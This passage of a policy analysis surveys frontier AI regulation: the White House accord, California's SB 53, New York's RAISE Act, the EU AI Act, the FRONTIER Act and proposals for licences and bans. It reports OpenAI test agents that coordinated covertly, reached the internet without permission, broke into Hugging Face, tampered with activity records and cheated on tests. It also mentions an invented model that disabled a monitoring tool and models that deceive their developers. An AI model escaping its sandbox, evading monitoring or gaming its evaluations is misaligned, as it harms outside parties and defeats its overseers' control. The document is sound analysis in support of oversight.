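Some of the companies' public statements fit this more hopeful version. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development. Huamani and Chan (2026) of the Associated Press, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that any of the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on joint action and partly on regulation. In July, 1,134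 people who work in AI had asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). But a company gives up very little by asking for a joint slowdown, and a company in the lead might benefit from one.

Other industries provide clearer cases of competitive pressure. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article by David Janků for the European think tank CFG, cites a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious next to competitors' vehicles.

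### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did limited immediate damage but exposed a gap in OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents a set of security tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. They were trying to cheat on the tests, and the information they took helped them score higher. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

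An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but ran models under evaluation on a separate system, which it did not monitor by default. OpenAI already knew how to monitor agents, so closing this gap didn't require a scientific breakthrough. Another company suffered the consequences, and OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose them. California and New York require a report only when an incident could kill or badly injure over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

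All this is evidence that OpenAI did too little safety work, but weaker evidence that competition was the reason. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in their own tests, which could have happened because the companies were all rushing or because nobody yet knew how to contain such systems. Chan and colleagues cite a similar report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, so commercial pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Extra effort might not have prevented the break-in either, because, according to the OpenAI employee, nobody could patch every weakness a creative AI might exploit.

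The incident also doesn't show that the agents had turned against their makers. "It's not gone rogue," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He argued that the system did what OpenAI had asked and cheated to do it. The distinction matters less to a regulator than it might seem, because a system that breaks into a stranger's computers to pass a test is dangerous either way.

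### The White House accord

Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Five of the executives came from AI developers: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Elon Musk (xAI) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The sixth was Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what each company agreed to have:

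- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes any problems

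These commitments are useful. They apply during training, so they cover models the public never sees, and a company that took them seriously would monitor its security tests. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that ignores the commitments faces no fine or order to stop. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

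In the invented example, an accord like this would not reduce the $12 billion reward for cutting corners. It might help indirectly if companies published their audits and each could see that the others were complying. A company that lied about its compliance might also face a lawsuit for misleading investors or customers, but that would punish the lie rather than the missing safety work.

The accord's supporters disagree about how much it achieved. Basu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that about two months later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. That suggests these companies don't think the accord is enough, although they may also want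 rules that would hold back their rivals.

It is too early to tell whether the accord has changed what the signatories do. Voluntary action can still matter, as OpenAI's two-week training pause shows, but a company would lose more ground by pausing during an acceleration. In the worked example above, software quality eventually doubles in two weeks, so a company that paused alone for that long would miss a full doubling that its rivals gained.

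### Acting before the onset

The European Union took about three years to pass its AI Act. In the same worked example, progress reaches ten times its starting pace about 17 months after full automation, so a legislature that began drafting a bill on the day of full automation might still be debating it by then. Lawmakers can move faster in an emergency, as many did during the pandemic in 2020, but those lawmakers relied heavily on existing agencies. A new inspectorate needs trained staff and access to the companies, and both take time to arrange even if the law passes quickly.

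Delay would also make a law harder to pass and enforce. Once AI did most of the research, fewer people would be able to judge whether the work was safe, and the company or government with the best system would have more power to resist outside control. CFG also emphasises that if governments wait until a developer releases a dangerous model, someone could steal it from the company first. CFG therefore wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development.

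A law can take effect in stages. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence of benefits and risks emerges. A statute could require reporting immediately and delay stricter duties until, for example, AI was doing a set share of a developer's research. This would make the law much less burdensome if the acceleration never came, but somebody would have to measure that share, and the developer would hold most of the data.

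### The view that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity and to take about as long to spread. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign buildings, jobs and habits. They argue that a system's abilities in a laboratory are a poor guide to its power in the world, where laws, customers and physical processes slow its adoption, and that this delay would give institutions time to adapt.

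Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model safe through changes to the model alone. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims, so they see spam filters, checks by banks and trained staff as better defences. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict who can build powerful models, because restrictions could concentrate the technology in a few companies and make everyone dependent on them.

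This is a good argument against regulating AI as though every new ability changed the economy overnight, but it applies less well to AI research inside a developer, which can put a new model to work almost at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need the rest of the economy to adopt them either. Resilience is also compatible with binding rules. If developers had to report incidents, banks and hospitals would learn what to defend against. The disagreement is sharper over licences and bans, which are hard to justify if AI will spread slowly and society can correct its mistakes along the way.

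### Rules that fix the wrong standard

Early rules could also require the wrong safety work. According to CFG's article, the first wave of AI policy concentrated on testing models before release. Those tests are designed for models that finish training before deployment, but some agents may keep learning while they work. Advanced models might also recognise a test and behave better during it. A detailed statute based on such tests could make companies spend years producing reassuring but nearly worthless results. Lawmakers are often slow to repeal a rule once compliance departments and consultants depend on it.

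Lawmakers can reduce this danger by putting lasting duties in the statute, such as keeping records, reporting incidents and admitting inspectors, while letting a regulator update the technical standards. Chan and colleagues also make better information one of their main priorities. But the less precisely the statute describes adequate safety work, the more easily a developer can argue that it complied. So a legislature acting this early can probably write firm rules about disclosure, but it should be less confident about the details of safety testing.

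### Delayed benefits

Safety rules could lead to more deaths by delaying medical progress. Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion could bring cures forward by years or decades. About 60 million people die each year. If faster AI progress would reduce that number by even 1%, a year's delay would result in about 600,000 additional deaths. Those deaths would be as irreversible as any catastrophe, even if the cures eventually arrived.

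The delay would also remove some risk. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay that led to 600,000 deaths would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 13,000. If faster progress would instead have halved the number of deaths that year, the reduction would have to be about 1 in 270. People who put the risk of extinction at several per cent will find even the second figure easy to reach, provided that the delay makes the technology safer, but it may save nobody if companies spend the year on paperwork.

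Most safety duties would also delay developers by much less than a year. Monitoring a security test, for example, might slow a developer by hours or days. The objection is much stronger against a long pause or a ban.

### Powers that favour one company

A government with the power to stop dangerous research can also use that power against companies it dislikes. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every developer except a favoured one. That developer might then gain a lead that no competitor could close, and the government would share in its power. Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" to Trump's political movement, so the danger is easy to imagine in the United States. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary among its members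 (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An order to halt a company's work would carry less authority if it came from a president's political allies.

But governments can favour some companies over others even without a statute. In August 2026, a White House meeting between officials and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia led to a new voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Under a published law, they could at least read the rules, demand reasons for a decision and challenge it in court.

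But courts are slow, so an order to stop a dangerous system may have to take effect before a judge can review it. Lawmakers could make such orders expire within days unless a court renewed them, and require the government to apply the same published test to every developer. A government acting in bad faith could still do a lot of damage before an order expired, particularly if AI progress was already accelerating.

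## Laws and bills that allow development and punish violations

All the laws and bills in this section impose duties on developers and penalise violations, without requiring a licence. The first American bill of this kind would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. The state laws that followed mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

### SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

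California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. If a breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later breaches.

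Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which requires much less. It took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same 10^26 threshold, but its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per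 violation.

New York's RAISE Act began much closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish and follow a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum fine will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

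Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026. The bill is closely related to the other two but also requires developers to bring in an independent auditor. California, by contrast, has no routine way of checking whether a developer follows its own framework.

Even a good audit has limited value if the developer's safety framework is weak. Under SB 53, a developer can comply by promising very little and doing it, but violates the law if it promises a lot and falls slightly short. A cautious company lawyer would therefore advise writing a vague framework. SB 1047 avoided this problem by setting a standard, "unreasonable risk", that did not depend on the company's promises, although such risk would have been hard to prove in court.

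### The EU AI Act and its code

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among those risks.

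These duties have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission, through its AI Office, has had the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines since 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press explains in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or require its developer to withdraw it from the European market, which could cost the company more than the fine.

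"Assess and reduce" is vague, so independent experts drafted a more detailed Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show it another way. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to define in advance how much risk they will accept and to send the AI Office a report on each model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

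### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after members of Congress began discussing OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the incident in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

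The bill sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months; register with the government |
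| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safety work is adequate |

A developer has to pass both financial tests to move up a tier. A company that spent $20 billion on a model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. (Whether the compute threshold picks out the right models is a separate question.)

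A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would leave less room for empty promises. Each framework would have to explain how the developer decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. An annual auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, and could demand access to records, staff and systems. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings.

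A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration statement on file. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the statement covers details such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the government cannot reject the statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without one is only $10,000 a day.

The bill's incident rules are broader than the state laws described above, which did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Under the bill, losing control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, and the developer must report it within 72 hours. A break-in by escaped agents would almost certainly count. The case of Alder, the invented developer whose model kept switching off a monitoring tool, is less clear. The bill doesn't define "loss of control",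 and Alder could argue that it never lost control. The bill also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and Alder could dispute both the deception and the increased risk.

Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million. The US attorney general can sue, as can any state attorney general who opts in, but a federal case takes priority over a state case about the same violations.

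### What the licensed verifiers could do

The auditor checks whether a developer kept its promises, while the verifier, which only the very largest developers have to hire, judges whether those promises were good enough. The verifier reports at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot change unfavorable findings before the government sees them. It reviews internal use as well as released models. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

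The verifier tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model is allowed to be more dangerous. A developer that expected its model to cure cancer could defend a level of risk that nobody would accept from a model that wrote advertisements, and the estimates of both benefits and risk would be guesses.

A developer that fails the test does not clearly break the law. It has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill sets fines for refusing access, missing these deadlines or misrepresenting the facts, but not for receiving a bad assessment, and it never directly orders the developer to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances, but it is unclear what penalty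 would back them. In an ordinary case, the main pressure on the developer would come from having to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Verifiers would have a reason to be strict, because the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

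This would take time to set up. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers then have up to a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the first verifier got its licence on the last of those 180 days, developers would have until mid-2028 to hire one. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher a few months earlier, by March 2028.

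### Emergency orders

As soon as the bill became law, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of its developer.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. Normally the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The government has to show adequate evidence at the hearing, although the Secretary picks the person who runs it.

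To continue the restrictions, the Secretary has to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then appeal. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

Apart from constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order had replaced it. A government could therefore halt a company's work for up to 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend its evidence to a judge. A second provisional order against the same activity would require materially different facts. But 45 days is a long time in this industry, and a halt of that length might ruin a smaller developer.

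The definition of the danger is also broader than it sounds. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as a cyberattack. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. Read literally, only the risk has to be present or impending, and the disaster itself could be years away. Some existing models might already meet that definition. A court would probably read "imminent" as adding a requirement, but the Secretary could make a good argument from the text for acting early.

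Orders would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models that learn substantially from its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid an order by making a small change. The developer could still move its computing power to an unrelated older model, as OpenAI largely did when it restricted Astra, unless the Secretary named that model as well.

Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance could lead to up to ten years in prison. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This only partly protects companies from improvised political orders, because the president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce, who can act without the Under Secretary's agreement.

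The table compares the bill with the measures described earlier. It leaves out Illinois's SB 315, whose main addition is the audit.

| Measure | Who has the main duties | Central duty | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Do not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
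| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
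| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Publish and follow a framework; the largest also hire a verifier | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not passed |

Whether fines of these sizes would deter a frontier developer depends on what it stands to gain by breaking the rules.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September its supporters asked House leaders to move faster (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. Smith thinks Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher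 oversight, but that state laws will continue to differ (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

### The dispute over pre-emption

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from making or enforcing rules that impose new obligations on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

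The sponsors argue that developers need a single set of rules, and one of them, Scott Peters, contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". The White House framework would go further. Biometric Update reports in *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* that the framework treats AI development as inherently interstate, with consequences for foreign policy and national security, and would bar states from regulating it. This argument has some merit, because a dangerous model affects people far from the state where its developer trained it, and California is badly placed to judge how a halt would affect competition with China.

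So far, the patchwork of state laws is less of a problem than the sponsors suggest. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Trahan's office calls the three state measures closely related, so a company could probably satisfy most of their requirements with one well-written framework. The burden would be heavier if twenty more states passed laws requiring different auditors and deadlines.

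Opponents fear that Congress will replace state laws with something weaker and then do nothing for years. They argued this most forcefully against the Great American AI Act, the broader draft from June described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Public Citizen called the draft disastrous in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* and pointed to Congress's repeated failure to pass meaningful protections.

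Commentators disagreed about whether the draft would override existing state laws. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought it could displace all three state measures, while the Washington Examiner reported that it would not override them. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

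The FRONTIER Act moved partly in that direction. It leaves states free to protect children, enforce general consumer protection and civil rights laws, and set rules for their own use of AI. It also lets state attorneys general sue under the federal law. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had criticised the draft, now supports the bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. But the bill's pre-emption of state laws has no end date, whereas the draft's would have expired after three years.

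The pre-emption clause would take effect at once, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. During that time, California could not enforce its own framework rule, and no federal rule would yet have replaced it. Congress could fix this by delaying pre-emption until the federal duties begin, without taking away anything developers have now. The clause would also protect all AI developers, including those too small for the federal rules, so states could not fill the gap left by those rules.

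The clause may also let states pass the kind of law that developers fought hardest. It blocks state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but SB 1047's central rule was a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A state could argue that such a ban falls outside all three subjects. Developers would reply that Congress meant federal law to cover the whole subject, and the courts would have to decide.

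The executive branch's power to displace state laws without Congress is also disputed. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since then and argues that no president or agency can override a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). That objection would not apply to the FRONTIER Act, because Congress can displace state law when it regulates interstate commerce.

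### Enforcement so far

There has been little enforcement of these laws so far, since New York's has not taken effect and California's has been in force for less than a year. An early dispute under California's law shows how hard it can be to enforce a company's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If a court accepted that argument, OpenAI would benefit from having written its framework unclearly.

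The European Commission has gone further. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the first reported use of the Commission's new powers, about a month after it got them, when it asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the developers, but in October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their agents hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. The power to demand answers was therefore useful before any fine was in prospect.

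Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

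The companies' best defence may be that both of their agents escaped during tests, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission has authority over such tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Whether the exemption protects OpenAI depends largely on which models were involved. It covers testing before release, so it offers little protection for a test of a model already on sale in Europe. For an unreleased model, the Commission could point to its own guidelines, which treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expect developers to manage systemic risk from then on. But guidelines cannot override the text of the Act. The Commission could also argue that the agents reached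 the real world, since the Act excludes "real world" testing from the exemption. That argument looks weaker, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated.

If the companies win this argument, a developer could use an unreleased model for months of AI research with very little oversight under the Act. The Commission could still fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a valid request for information. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by explicitly covering internal use.

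## Licences, pauses and bans, and whether regulators could act in time

Unlike the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, which let a developer keep working until somebody stops it, other proposals would make the developer wait for permission to start. The main ones come from two campaign groups and two pairs of members of Congress, and none has become law. Their supporters think AI development could accelerate too quickly for regulators to keep up, so they don't want safety to depend on regulators acting in time.

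### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technology, sorts AI systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree. The first is autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks, or act in the real world, without much human oversight. The second is generality, a wide scope that includes tasks the system was never trained for. The third is intelligence, which means matching human experts at what the system does best.

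| Tier | System | Needed for training | Needed for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | A safety audit by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approval of the developer's estimate that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | A certified mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including that people can control it |
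| 4 | Above 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Banned | Banned |

The authority in the developer's own country decides whether to allow training, while deployment needs approval in every country where people could use the system. The top tier is a cap on compute that lasts until countries agree to raise it. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 116 days to perform 10^27 operations.

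In February 2025 the institute put OpenAI's o3 model in tier 2. Today's best agents probably belong in tier 3, since they can do a day's skilled work with little supervision. Their developers would have to prove, among other things, that the agents would never resist being switched off. Nobody can prove this about a large neural network, and any proof would first need a mathematical definition of "resist". Tier 3 therefore amounts to a ban on deployment until AI can write programs that come with such proofs and can replace neural networks, which the institute hopes will happen soon.

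If "deployment" in that ban means release to the public, a developer could still train a tier 3 system under an approved plan and use it internally to design the next one.

The standards set no penalties. Proposals in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, partly fill this gap. He wants strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so that a developer would pay for any harm even if it had taken reasonable care. He also wants to build the compute caps into AI chips, using security features like those in modern phones. The caps would be easier to enforce because only a handful of companies make such chips, but chips already in data centres might lack these features. Liability has a more basic limit, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

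### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test models, into independent regulators. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, proposes three licences:

- a training licence for anyone training a model with more than 10^25 operations, who would have to present detailed plans for reducing the risks and shutting the system down
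- a compute licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are
- an application licence for anyone building on a licensed model, with automatic approval unless the changes make the model significantly more capable

The compute threshold is very low. About 100 of the chips in the earlier example would reach it, so the licence would cover some universities and small companies. The threshold does have some logic, because a data centre just below it would need more than three years to train a model that required a training licence.

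ControlAI would also ban building any AI that surpasses people in general tasks, can escape its intended environment, or improves other AI systems, however little compute it used. Every system would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The regulator could withdraw a developer's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges against it, and a safety board could order a model shut down.

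Of all these proposals, the ban on AI improving AI would restrict the research loop most directly. Read literally, it would halt work at every frontier developer, since AI now writes most of their code. ControlAI may intend a narrower ban, but the regulator would have to decide how much help from a coding assistant to allow. The rule on escape would be easier to enforce, at least after an escape had happened. Under this rule, a regulator could have withdrawn OpenAI's licence after its agents broke into Hugging Face, without proving that anyone had been careless.

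### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Nobody could deploy an advanced AI system commercially without taking part and handing over whatever the department needed for its tests, which could include the model itself. A developer that deployed one anyway would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

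Under the bill, a developer has to take the tests to deploy a model but doesn't have to pass them, so a company that cooperated fully could deploy a model that had done badly. The bill would probably not stop a company from using a model internally either. It would, however, give the government first-hand evidence, which any licensing body would need, and require the department to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

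The bill defines an advanced system as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the summary on Congress Docket, a site that tracks bills. The energy secretary could write a different definition, but only with the approval of Congress, so the definition could stay out of date for a long time. The bill defines incidents broadly, including loss of control, "scheming behavior" by a model, and attempts at either.

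### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) summarises the bill, whose full text is public. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

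Developers would also have to stop work at once on any system that takes 10^25 or more operations to train. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Unless the department's rules covered internal use, a company might use a model to do research before it was approved.

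The penalties are the harshest in any of these proposals. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also presents the bill as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their promises to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards.

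It is less clear which models the ban would cover. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. They published it the day OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The wording Stan describes is narrower. But Casar also told reporters that the bill bans systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or modifying their own functions, whereas Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. Current models sometimes misrepresent their own work, so a strict ban on deception could cover products already on sale.

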